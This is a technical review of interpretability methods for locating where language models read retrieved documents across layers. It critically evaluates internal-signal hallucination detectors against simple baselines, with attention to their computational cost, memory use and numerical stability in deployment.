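Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time and found that the effect depended on how they scored the model. When they scored Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. Removing middle and late layers also did substantial damage when the models had to write out their answers.

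They interpret this as evidence that reasoning and coherence depend on the deeper layers. Errors that build up over a long answer could produce the same pattern, even if the removed layer plays no part in reading the context. If removing a layer ruins 1% of tokens, a one-token answer is almost always unaffected, but the chance of writing 200 tokens without an error is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%.

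In the task most relevant to RAG, the model looks up a value by its key. Removing one of the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while removing any later layer made almost no difference. In the older LLaMA-1 7B, removing layer 8 or layer 10 also lowered accuracy.

The results don't justify Song and colleagues' conclusion that early layers do most of the retrieval. Removing an early layer also damaged performance on MMLU, which supplies no document, so the first layers may be necessary for every task. The lookup task also used the option-scoring method that had hidden the role of later layers on MMLU, and it may have hidden their role here too. And if several middle layers can each copy the value, removing any one of them will do no harm. Leave-one-out has the same problem when two sentences both name Peru, because removing one leaves the other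 in place.

### Dropping the document from one layer

A more selective test keeps the layer but stops it from reading part of the document. The key–value (KV) cache stores the vectors that each layer's attention heads use to find and copy earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to process the prompt again for every new token. In *DepthKV*, Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026) pruned this cache in one layer at a time, discarding the vectors for the tokens that had received the least attention.

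The experiments tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on summarizing long documents. Disabling certain layers sharply reduced performance, but these layers varied with the model and the dataset. Disabling some others made almost no difference or even improved the summaries. A permutation test rejected the hypothesis that all layers matter equally. The size of the differences is harder to judge because the charts rescale each set of scores to a standard deviation of 1, which makes even small drops look large.

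Protecting the two middle layers from pruning seemed to help in some cases but not in others. With the same total memory, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several documents, from 47% to 66%. But another version that protected the same two layers and divided the remaining memory differently scored 45%. Protecting the middle layers also lowered Gemma's score on government reports. The 66% is therefore not evidence that models read documents in the middle layers.

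This kind of pruning can miss a layer that reads the document, because it keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, and those may include the answer. It can also wrongly suggest that the model reads from a particular layer when it answers. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer prune while the model is still processing the document in chunks, so losing an early passage can change how the model represents later ones.

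Output length also complicates the results. The correlation between summary quality and output length ranged from 0.52 to 0.99 across layers. The quality score counts words shared with a reference summary, so a summary that stops early will usually score worse. A sensitive layer may therefore affect when the model stops writing rather than what it takes from the document. Measuring the probability the model assigns to a fixed answer would remove the effect of length.

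### Blocking the question's view of the document

A document can also affect an answer by changing how the model processes the question. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, studied this in models that accept both text and images. Their prompts contain a false statement, such as one that places the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, followed by the name or a picture of the subject and a question about it. They stop the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement in layers 0 through $k$, leaving all other routes open, and measure

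$$M = \log P(\text{memory answer}) - \log P(\text{document answer})$$

For subjects named in text, blocking attention shifted the models strongly towards the memory answer. The shift often peaked when the blocking reached the middle layers and fell slightly when it extended further. This suggests that the relevant information from the document reaches the subject's tokens by about the middle of the model.

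Paraselli and colleagues then blocked attention again but restored the feed-forward outputs at the subject's tokens to their normal values. Suppose "Tanzania" and "Peru" normally have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.90, which gives $M=-2.9$. Blocking attention changes them to 0.60 and 0.30, so $M=0.7$. With the feed-forward outputs restored, they are 0.08 and 0.85, and $M=-2.4$. This undoes about 85% of the shift in $M$, so most of the effect of blocking attention must have passed through those feed-forward blocks.

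Restoring the outputs in the real models also undid most of the shift. Paraselli and colleagues conclude that when "Kilimanjaro" in the question attends to the false statement, the feed-forward blocks become less likely to recall "Tanzania". Researchers would not be able to locate this effect if they measured only at the last token, and would not detect it at all if they measured only copying.

When the prompt showed the subject in a picture, blocking attention had little effect. Gemma 3 12B gave the remembered country for 83% of buildings shown in pictures, but for 2% of those named in text. The researchers suspected that the models need more layers to identify what is in a picture, and that the feed-forward blocks have already recalled the fact by then. To test this, they fed the picture's hidden states from later layers back into the first layer. The models then gave fewer memory answers,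 often close to the rate for text.

The experiment leaves the last token free to read the document at every layer, so it can't show when that token stops reading.

### How other layers can compensate

Suppose heads in layers 10 and 20 can both copy "Peru" to the answer position. The table compares a model that can answer with either copy alone to one that needs both.

| Intervention | Either copy is enough | Both copies are necessary |
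|---|---|---|
| Block layers 0 through $k$ | Answer changes once $k$ reaches 20 | Answer changes once $k$ reaches 10 |
| Block layer $k$ and everything above | Answer survives if $k$ is above 10 | Answer survives if $k$ is above 20 |
| Block one layer | No layer matters | Layers 10 and 20 both matter |

In the first model, blocking from the bottom suggests that reading happens at layer 20, blocking from the top suggests layer 10, and blocking one layer at a time suggests that it doesn't happen at all. Each result correctly describes the effect of its own intervention. Running the test in both directions would reveal the redundancy if both tests block the same tokens. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz blocked from the top and Paraselli and colleagues from the bottom, but they used different models and blocked different routes.

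Later layers can also change their output when earlier heads are disabled, so the drop in score can differ from what those heads contributed. For example, if several heads together add 5 to the score of "Peru" and a later head subtracts 30% of whatever they add, the score is 3.5. Disabling heads that contribute 3 of the 5 leaves 2, from which the later head subtracts only 0.6, so the score becomes 1.4. It has dropped by 2.1, although the disabled heads had contributed 3.

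One way to separate the direct effect from this response is to subtract one layer's contribution from a later layer's input while keeping the outputs of the layers in between unchanged. Csordás and colleagues do this in a variant of their experiment. This variant shows which layers build directly on each other, while the full experiment shows the effect after every later layer has responded.

### Having an effect is not the same as being necessary

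*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studies how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The study breaks the hidden state at layer 9 into 1,024 possible features and finds some that are much more active when a particular name is the correct answer.

Removing one of these features lowered the correct name's lead over the wrong one by about 0.7 logits when the feature matched the correct name, and hardly changed it otherwise. But the average lead was 3.7 logits, so the odds in favour of the correct name fell only from about 41:1 to about 20:1. The model therefore didn't need the feature to get the answer right.

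With fifteen features removed at once, the model still chose the correct name in 98% of prompts. Munigety attributes this to redundant pathways, but the evidence for them is weaker than it appears. The ten strongest features belong to ten different names, so most of the removed features probably had little to do with the correct answer in any one prompt. The correct name's lead of 3.7 logits could survive their removal even without redundant pathways.

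The size of the lead also affects the other experiments. Song and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B lost less accuracy from layer removal when the prompt included evidence for the answer, especially in the middle and later layers. They interpret this as greater robustness. But the evidence may simply have given the correct answer a bigger lead, so that the same damage changed fewer answers. Reporting the change in log-probability alongside accuracy would help distinguish the two explanations.

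A feature's effect can also change while the feature remains easy to detect. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the name features were still strongly active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. So an intervention that validates a measure for one prompt format may not validate it for another.

### What a valid layer profile should look like

The studies roughly agree on the layer depth at which the model finishes preparing earlier tokens. In the capitals and arithmetic tasks, freezing those tokens halfway through the layers did no harm, and skipping layers in the second half of the Llama models had little effect on later tokens. For short factual questions, the last token seems to have the information it needs by about two thirds to three quarters of the way through the layers.

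The depth at which a model reads the context varies with the task. *Recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, an older forum post, found that information moved to the last token of GPT2-XL around layers 10 to 15 of 48 when the model completed a familiar phrase, and around layer 30 when it recalled a fact. The depth also varies with the model, as the SQuAD results for Mistral and Yi show, so there is no one layer where every profile should peak.

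The noise test gives a more specific prediction for a particular model and task. Suppose accuracy is 5% with noise from layer 8 upward, 10% from layer 16, 70% from layer 24 and 75% with no noise. Of the 70 points gained, 60 come from leaving layers 16 to 23 intact. A measure of how much the model reads at each layer should have most of its total in those layers. This assumes that the layers don't duplicate one another's work and that the noise itself does little damage.

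The other interventions predict different things:

| Intervention | Prediction for a valid measure |
|---|---|
| Freezing the document's tokens, or skipping layers there | Changes at those tokens stop mattering above the depth where the intervention becomes harmless. Reading by the answer token may continue. |
| Removing one layer, or dropping the document from it | Layers with higher scores cause larger losses in the answer's log-probability, unless other layers compensate. |
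| Blocking the question's view of the document | Scores at the subject's tokens are high in the early and middle layers for text and low for pictures. |

A measure of the document's accumulated effect, such as the distance between hidden states with and without it, should have a different profile. It should rise while the model reads and can stay high afterwards, because the residual stream keeps what the heads add. With the logit lens, the effect may appear later still, since the model may read "Peru" several layers before its output step can decode it. So the model could have read the document early even if Kim and colleagues' measure rises late.

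In Lookback Lens, the most useful layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat for detecting unsupported text were 13 to 20. On SQuAD, noise became harmless to the base version of that model at layers 25 to 27. These results are compatible, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differ and a layer that helps detect unsupported text isn't necessarily one that the answer depends on. A proper test would compute the lookback ratios for a set of answers and measure how blocking each layer's access to the document affects those same answers.

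## Does the signal predict errors better than simpler ones?

A measure could pass every test so far and still detect errors poorly, because a model can misread a document it relies on, or recall a fact that the document happens to support. Suppose 60 of 100 answers come from the document and 40 from memory, and six answers in each group are unsupported. A measure that identified the source perfectly would place 6 of the 12 unsupported answers and 34 of the 88 supported ones in the memory group. Its AUROC as an error detector would be only 0.56.

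An operator who wants an alarm therefore has to compare the measure with cheaper signals.

### Trivial predictors

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues compare ReDeEP, which combines scores for attention heads and feed-forward blocks, with a naive classifier that uses only the type of task. The classifier flags every RAGTruth answer written from structured data, all of which describe businesses, and no other answers.

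| Model | ReDeEP, descriptions | ReDeEP, questions | ReDeEP, summaries | ReDeEP, all tasks | Naive classifier, all tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama2-7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 | 0.712 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 | 0.728 |

For all three models, ReDeEP's AUROC is higher on the pooled data than on any single task. The naive classifier comes within 0.03 of that pooled AUROC for each model, and its yes-or-no output correlates more strongly with the labels than ReDeEP's score does.

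It does well because the tasks have very different error rates. In the full dataset, 86% of Llama2-7B's business descriptions contained unsupported text, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

A small example shows how this produces a high AUROC. Take 10 descriptions, 9 of them bad, and 20 other answers, 8 of them bad. That makes 17 bad answers and 13 good ones, or 221 pairs. Give every description a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0:

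- In 108 pairs, the bad answer is a description and the good one isn't, so the bad answer scores higher.
- In 8 pairs it is the other way round, and the good answer scores higher.
- In the other 105 pairs, both answers belong to the same group and tie, which counts as half.

The AUROC is (108 + 52.5)/221, or 0.73. Within each group every pair is a tie, so the AUROC there is exactly 0.5.

For the real test set, the published precision and recall figures imply that 123 of Llama2-7B's 150 descriptions, 52 of its 150 answers to questions and 51 of its 150 summaries were bad. About 27% of the pairs of one bad and one good response come from the same task. If the per-task and pooled results use the same scores, ReDeEP ranked about 55% of the same-task pairs and about 80% of the different-task pairs correctly. The naive classifier ranks 50% and 79% correctly.

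The result of 0.395 on descriptions is less than two standard errors below 0.5, and only 27 descriptions were good, so it is weak evidence that the score reversed.

Dubanowska and colleagues suspect that detectors respond to the format of the structured data. A linear probe on Llama2-7B's last layer identified prompts containing that format with an AUROC of 1.0, which shows that the information is available but doesn't establish that ReDeEP uses it. Alternatively, models may really rely less on the supplied data when they write business descriptions, in which case a good measure of context use should give those descriptions worse scores. Even so, separating questions from business descriptions doesn't help an operator whose system only answers questions.

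Pooling answers from several models creates the same problem. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that error rates on RAGTruth's questions range from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. With equal numbers of answers from each of the dataset's six models, a score based only on which model wrote the answer would reach an AUROC of about 0.73 on those questions.

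Reporting each task separately, as Yeh and colleagues recommended, remedies the problem of mixed tasks. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this and adds a macro average, the unweighted average of the per-task results. The naive classifier would score 0.5 on a macro average of AUROCs.

A logistic regression on the hidden states at one layer is a slightly more complex baseline. On Llama2-7B, it scored 0.690 on questions, 0.656 on descriptions and 0.638 on summaries, higher than ReDeEP on all three. On Llama3-8B, it scored 0.875 on questions but was at or near chance on the other two tasks.

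These comparisons are rough. Dubanowska and colleagues report the probe's results from its best layer, which favours the probe. But the probe's AUROCs equal the average of its accuracy on bad answers and its accuracy on good ones, so they seem to come from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. Using decisions usually lowers an AUROC.

### The model's own confidence

The probability that a model assigns to its own answer takes almost no extra computation to obtain. LUMINA had a higher AUROC than length-normalised entropy, a measure based on those probabilities, in all seven comparisons in its own paper. But a score with a higher AUROC can be little more than a better measurement of the same uncertainty, and a score can also catch errors that confidence misses even if its AUROC is lower.

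Partial correlation separates the two cases. Let $s$ be the score, $e$ the error and $u$ the model's uncertainty. The correlation between score and error after controlling for uncertainty is

$$r_{se\cdot u} = \frac{r_{se}-r_{su}\,r_{eu}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{su}^2)(1-r_{eu}^2)}}$$

If the score has a correlation of 0.5 with errors, and uncertainty has a correlation of 0.6 with both, then the correlation between the score and errors after controlling for uncertainty is $(0.5-0.36)/0.64$, or about 0.22. Uncertainty accounts for more than half of the original correlation.

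*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) applied this test to probes on the hidden states of 14 models. Each probe learned to pick out tokens that the model predicted worse than its confidence would suggest. In the smallest GPT-2, the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the prediction loss. Controlling for the probability of the top token and the length of the hidden state vector lowered this to 0.289. Across the 14 models, the controls removed between 44% and 76% of the correlation, with an average of 60.3%.

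The 60% may be an underestimate, because the top token's probability is only one feature of the output. When Carmichael also controlled for the entropy of the prediction, the correlation in Qwen2.5-7B fell by 84%, from 0.650 to 0.103.

The amount that remains varies widely between models. The last column of the table adds another control, a small network trained to predict the loss from the final layer.

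| Model | Correlation after controlling for confidence | After also controlling for the final layer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.300 | 0.144 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.288 | 0.140 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |

The main evidence that architecture causes these differences comes from Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data with a similar procedure. The two Pythia sizes with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, and so did a version of the larger one trained on deduplicated data. The other six sizes scored 0.21 to 0.38.

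This evidence doesn't fully support the title. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same hidden-state size, yet one scores over three times as high as the other. Carmichael attributes that difference to training. Scores also varied widely during training. The larger 24-layer Pythia scored 0.113 at step 32,000, 0.214 at step 64,000 and 0.106 at the end, so at one checkpoint it would have counted as one of the healthy models. A safer conclusion is that an operator has to test each model, since a result from one model is weak evidence about another of the same size.

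Carmichael's probes predict the loss on Wikipedia text, not unsupported answers, so the 60% figure doesn't apply to ReDeEP or LUMINA. The same test is still worth running on both, especially LUMINA, because the entropy-based part of its internal score accounted for much of that score's performance.

The practical gain from the probes was small. When the probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 10% of GPT-2's tokens, 10.8% of all errors were caught by the probe but missed by the monitor. Flagging tokens at random instead of using the probe would have caught 8.1% that the monitor missed. When each flagged 20%, the figures were 14.9% for the probe and 13.0% for random flagging.

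Carmichael also tried the probes on three sets of questions. At a 20% flag rate, in seven of nine combinations of model and question set, the probes caught errors that confidence had missed, amounting to 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors. There is no random baseline for these results, but if confidence catches between a fifth and a half of the errors, flagging 20% of answers at random would catch another 10% to 16% of all errors. The probes may therefore have added nothing here. On answers that were wrong but confident and fluent, their AUROC was 0.499 to 0.568.

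Two monitors that each flag 20% of answers can together flag up to 40%. A fairer test would compare the pair with a monitor that uses only confidence and flags as many answers as the pair does.

### Answer length

Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If each claim has a 5% chance of being unsupported, an answer with two claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with ten claims has about a 40% chance. Any score that tends to rise with length, such as the highest value over an answer's tokens, will therefore appear to detect errors.

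*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) removed answer length as a shortcut by matching supported and unsupported answers by word count. It tested four models of about 4 to 14 billion parameters on HotpotQA and SQuAD. After matching, length alone had an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.530. Perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, still reached 0.811 to 0.908.

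The way the unsupported answers were made probably explains much of why such a simple signal appears to perform so well. The supported answers came from ordinary RAG, but the unsupported ones came from asking the model to change a name, date or other detail. The model would usually be unlikely to write the altered detail by itself, so high perplexity may only show that it was asked to make a change.

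*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) found that errors a model makes on request are much easier to detect than errors that arise naturally. The paper's fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model wrote wrong answers on purpose, but 0.671 and 0.663 on two datasets of natural errors.

Ansari and Agrahari's own external check points the same way. They scored 875 answers to RAGTruth questions, where the errors arose naturally:

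| Signal | Lowest of four scoring models | Highest | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 0.515 | 0.615 | 0.584 |
| Mean token probability | 0.613 | 0.646 | 0.632 |
| Distance between answer and document embeddings | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.519 |
| All features combined | 0.629 | 0.650 | 0.643 |

They present these results as evidence that the signal is not an artefact of the edited answers. But perplexity predicts errors only slightly better than chance, and the combined score is barely better than mean token probability alone. The answers also come from several models with very different error rates, so even this small signal could come partly from recognising each model's style. The scoring models hadn't written the answers themselves, which may have lowered the AUROCs.

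The study's most useful finding for this subject is that confidence can mislead when the system retrieves only one passage. In that setting, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.285 for Gemma-3-4B's answers on HotpotQA and 0.200 for Qwen2.5-14B's on SQuAD, meaning that unsupported answers tended to be more probable than supported ones. Ansari and Agrahari found that the models sometimes completed a plausible answer from memory when the passage lacked the decisive fact. With two passages, both AUROCs rose to about 0.75.

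The reversal for Qwen rests on only seven supported answers out of 100, so its size is very uncertain. Still, a measure of context use should detect confident answers from memory that the document doesn't support, and Ansari and Agrahari didn't test such a measure. In these two cases, their best signal was the distance between the embeddings of the answer and the document, which requires no access to the model's layers. A layer measure would have to outperform both that distance and perplexity.

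### Another dataset

Dubanowska and colleagues tuned ReDeEP's settings on one dataset and tested it on another, using Llama3-8B.

| Tested on | Settings from the same dataset | Settings from the other dataset |
|---|---:|---:|
| RAGTruth | 0.754 | 0.723 |
| Dolly | 0.622 | 0.501 |

RAGTruth's settings were useless on Dolly. Dolly's settings score 0.723 on RAGTruth, which seems good, but the naive classifier scores about the same there, so the settings may do little more than separate the tasks.

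Detectors trained on RAGTruth also did poorly on SQuAD. With Llama2-7B, ReDeEP scored 0.516, logistic regression 0.514 and SAPLMA 0.552. A logistic regression trained on SQuAD itself reached 0.686. The hidden states therefore contained a usable signal, but the regression trained on RAGTruth didn't detect it.

Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that every method performs no better than random on new data. Their results for ReDeEP and SAPLMA are close to that, but the conclusion is less certain for the simpler probes, because their AUROCs again seem to be calculated from yes-or-no decisions rather than scores. Calculated this way, a probe that flags every answer gets 0.5, even if its scores rank the answers perfectly. One of their probes flagged every answer in most of the tests between RAGTruth tasks, with a recall of 1 and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. It may have lost the signal, or only its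 threshold may have been wrong, which an operator could fix with a small number of labelled examples.

### TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues tested ReDeEP on a new dataset of answers written by other models. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers to questions from five existing collections. Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a large commercial model wrote the answers, and several people labelled each answer. About 35% of the answers were unsupported. The documents average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000.

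| Detector | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.795 | 0.675 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.663 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.766 | 0.694 |
| The same judge with three examples | 0.764 | 0.692 |
| The same judge with an optimised prompt | 0.743 | 0.670 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.729 | 0.614 |
| ReDeEP with Llama2-13B | 0.600 | 0.531 |
| ReDeEP with Llama2-7B | 0.593 | 0.535 |

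SelfCheckGPT generates several answers and checks whether they agree, and the judge reads the document and the answer. ReDeEP came last by a wide margin. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.52, almost the same as ReDeEP's.

Part of the gap comes from the setup. ReDeEP has to store a model's full attention matrices, whose size grows with the square of the text's length. On a graphics card with 95 GB of memory, 14% of the answers were too long for the 7B model and 22% for the 13B model, so Chen and colleagues gave them a default score of 0.5. If comparisons involving those answers were no better than chance, ReDeEP's AUROC on the rest would be about 0.63 for the 7B model and 0.66 for the 13B model, which would still put it last. The judge and SelfCheckGPT also use much stronger models than Llama 2, so the table compares whole systems rather than the value of internal and external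 signals.

TRIVIA+ contains no answers by Llama models, so ReDeEP had to score text that its model didn't write. On RAGTruth, switching from a model's own answers to those of all six models lowered the AUROC from 0.747 to 0.737 for Llama2-7B and from 0.798 to 0.727 for Llama2-13B. The true drop could be larger, since mixing answers from six models with different error rates may have raised the AUROC for the combined answers.

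Chen and colleagues take ReDeEP's lower scores on TRIVIA+ than on RAGTruth as evidence that TRIVIA+ is harder. The naive classifier's results suggest, more simply, that the scores fell because TRIVIA+ contains only questions, so task type can't help. ReDeEP's scores there are close to the 0.60 to 0.65 it reached on RAGTruth's questions alone.

But TRIVIA+ also has a shortcut, because the share of bad answers varies by collection, from 14% for questions about COVID to 50% for DROP, which requires reasoning over paragraphs. A score based only on a question's collection would have an AUROC of about 0.66, higher than ReDeEP's measured result.

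The labels also limit how well any detector can do. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected several votes on each answer.

### Reasons to use an internal score anyway

A measure of context use could also help diagnose the cause of an error. Suppose a system gives the wrong drug dose. If the model didn't use a correct guideline, an engineer might change the prompt or the model. If it copied an outdated guideline, the engineer has to fix the document collection. Output confidence can't distinguish these cases, but a valid measure of context use could, even if its AUROC for errors were no better than the 0.56 in the first example. For this purpose, the tests with known sources and disabled layers matter more than RAGTruth does, because they check whether the score really measures context use.

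An internal score might also locate the error within an answer. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend testing this, and in 2025 they knew of no method based only on internal states that had been tested this way. Furumai and colleagues have since tested CORTEX on individual tokens, using the errors that people marked in RAGTruth's answers to questions. Restricting the test to questions removes the task-type shortcut. Their second dataset, HalluRAG, labels only whole sentences, so they counted every token in an incorrect sentence as incorrect. On that dataset, a score that correctly flagged only a wrong date would be penalized for not flagging the rest of the sentence.

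Some newer scores, such as LUMINA, also need less tuning than ReDeEP, which removes one reason a detector might fail on new data. But Kuleshova and colleagues' lower results for LUMINA on single tasks suggest that less tuning doesn't solve the problem of pooled tasks.

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) breaks hidden states into many features, most of them inactive at any one time, and uses these to detect errors. It reports AUROCs above 0.80 on RAGTruth and Dolly with Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B. The RAGTruth results pool all three tasks. For the 7B model, 0.80 is well above the naive classifier's 0.712, but for the 13B model the naive classifier already reaches 0.809.

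## Computing the signal while a model serves requests

Researchers usually compute these scores on stored answers, with full access to an open model. An operator has to compute them while users wait, and may not have access to the necessary parts of the model.

### Who can reach what

The developer of a model, or a host that runs an open model, can read its weights, hidden states and attention. A customer who uses the model through an API gets only text and perhaps the probabilities of some tokens. The customer therefore can't use LUMINA's internal score, Lookback Lens, ReDeEP or any displacement measure without scoring the answers with a smaller open model.

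Some APIs don't return enough information even for the simplest comparison. Bouke's gap needs the probability of a fixed answer without the document, so the API has to accept that answer as input and return a probability for each of its tokens. Many APIs would return probabilities only for text the model has just written. LUMINA's external score needs the 100 most probable tokens at each position and their embeddings.

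Yu and colleagues tested how much the level of access to the model matters for CRM, their displacement measure. Their classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.579 over nine models when it used only features from the generated text and the output probabilities, and 0.833 when it used only hidden states. Publication dates may explain much of the 0.833, so the benefit of hidden states for detecting context use could be smaller than this difference.

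Anyone who stores hidden states also has to protect them. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the state at the last token identifies the whole prompt in principle, so a log of hidden states could be as sensitive as a log of prompts.

### The extra work for each measure

A model processes about 2,250 tokens to serve a request with a 2,000-token document, a 50-token question and a 200-token answer. The table shows roughly how many more tokens each measure adds for this request.

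| Measure | What it reads | Extra passes | Extra tokens | Earliest result |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Perplexity | Output probabilities | None | 0 | During the answer |
| Lookback Lens | Attention weights | None | 0 | During the answer |
| ReDeEP, FACTUM | Attention weights, hidden states | None | 0 | During the answer |
| LI | Hidden states | One, question only | 50 | Before the answer |
| CRM | Hidden states | One, question only | 50 | Before the answer |
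| Bouke's gap | Output probabilities | One, no document | 250 | After each sentence |
| LUMINA | Output probabilities, hidden states | One, random document | 2,250 | During the answer |
| LUMINA, restarting the second run for each answer token | Same | 200 | 430,000 | During the answer |
| ContextCite, 32 runs | Output probabilities | 32 | 40,000 | After a statement |
| Context length probing | Output probabilities | 2,000 | 2,500,000 | After the answer |

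The two LUMINA rows give the same scores. Once the answer is complete, a single pass can score all 200 tokens, because the prediction at each position depends only on earlier tokens. To produce scores while the model is still writing, the second run needs one pass per answer token. If it keeps its own key–value cache, each pass processes only the new token instead of processing the whole prompt again.

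An operator could further reduce the computation LUMINA needs by using the same random document for every request. If the document comes first in the prompt, the operator can reuse its cache, which leaves 250 extra tokens to process. Yeh and colleagues found that the choice of random document made little difference, though they did not test this shortcut.

Token counts don't include the computation for the logit lens, which LI, LUMINA and ReDeEP apply at many layers. Sun and colleagues state that ReDeEP takes about as long as the fastest methods they compared it with, but Tan and colleagues found ReDeEP's scores slow to compute even on a very small model. An operator should time the whole calculation on the hardware that will run it.

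Recording hidden states takes less computation than interpreting them with the lens. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) feeds the states from all layers and tokens into a small classifier. It describes the overhead as modest compared with running the model, and notes that the classifier can process earlier tokens while the model generates the next one.

### Memory for attention matrices

Lookback Lens and ReDeEP need no second run, but storing all the attention weights they might use takes an enormous amount of memory. Each head has a weight for every pair of positions. For a prompt of $n$ tokens on a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, at two bytes per weight, the full matrices take

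$$32 \times 32 \times n^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes}$$

For a 10,000-token prompt, that is about 205 GB. Doubling the prompt to 20,000 tokens quadruples it to 819 GB. Nearly half the entries are zero because tokens can't attend to later ones, but storing only the other entries still takes about 102 GB for the shorter prompt.

The memory needed for hidden states grows only in proportion to the length of the text. With 4,096 numbers per state, the hidden states from all 32 layers take up about 2.6 GB for the same 10,000 tokens.

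Both measures use only the attention weights from the answer tokens, not the full matrices. The weights for one answer token take about 20 MB, and Lookback Lens can reduce them to 1,024 ratios and discard them before the next token. Computing the scores this way should avoid most of the memory failures that Chen and colleagues had with ReDeEP on long documents. But it requires changes to the serving software, because fast attention code doesn't normally write the weights to memory.

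### Before, during or after the answer

The system can compute LI and CRM before the model writes anything, so it still has time to fetch another document or decline the request. But every user has to wait for this computation. Yu and colleagues report that the slowest 1% of requests to their prototype server took at least 452 milliseconds, nearly twice the average, though the doubts about the server's hardware apply to this figure too.

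Token scores arrive while the user is reading. With windows of eight tokens, Lookback Lens could flag a wrong dose soon after it appears, but the user may already have seen it unless the system holds back the text. LUMINA averages token scores over the whole answer, so its score keeps changing until the last token. If the first 100 tokens average 0.1 and the next 100 average 0.5, the score is 0.1 halfway through and 0.3 at the end.

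ContextCite needs a finished statement, so it is better suited to explaining an answer that another signal has already flagged.

### The same request can get a different verdict

A score can also change when neither the request nor the model has changed. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of addition affects the result. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 101. On a graphics card, the order can depend on how many requests the server processes together.

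*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measures how much this affects probes. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews or detect spam, using hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri trained each probe at a batch size of 4 and one numerical precision, then tested it at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and at other precisions.

At the last prompt token, accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. But accuracy hides changes that cancel out. If 15 correct verdicts in 1,000 become wrong and 12 wrong ones become right, 27 have changed, although accuracy has fallen by only 0.3 points. Khatri therefore compared the verdicts one by one:

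| Where the probe reads | Average accuracy change (points) | Verdicts that changed | When both runs wrote the same tokens | When they wrote different tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last prompt token | 0.04 | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.18 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 0.23 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 0.31 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

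The share of verdicts that changed was two to nine times the change in accuracy. Most of those verdicts changed because rounding led the model to write different text. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by token 20 the runs were on different tokens in 25% of cases. In 32-bit precision, it changed no tokens and none of 201,960 verdicts.

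The label in these tests applied to the prompt, so a changed verdict always indicated instability. A context-use score, however, could correctly differ between runs. If one run answers "Peru" from the document and the other answers "Tanzania" from memory, the scores should differ. To test the measure alone, an operator can feed the same finished answer through the model under both configurations.

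Some measures of context use are probably more sensitive to rounding than Khatri's probes. In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved Llama's hidden state at the last prompt token by about 1.3% of its length. A displacement measure could pick up that movement even if the document had no effect, so very small displacements are weak evidence of context use. LUMINA's internal score depends on the model's top word, which rounding can change when two words are nearly tied. In Khatri's tests, the top word changed about 15 times as often as a probe's verdict.

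The study used small batches, two fairly easy tasks and models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Rounding mainly affected cases close to the decision boundary, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.05 percentage points. Safety monitors often work on harder cases with more scores near the boundary, so rounding may change their verdicts more often.

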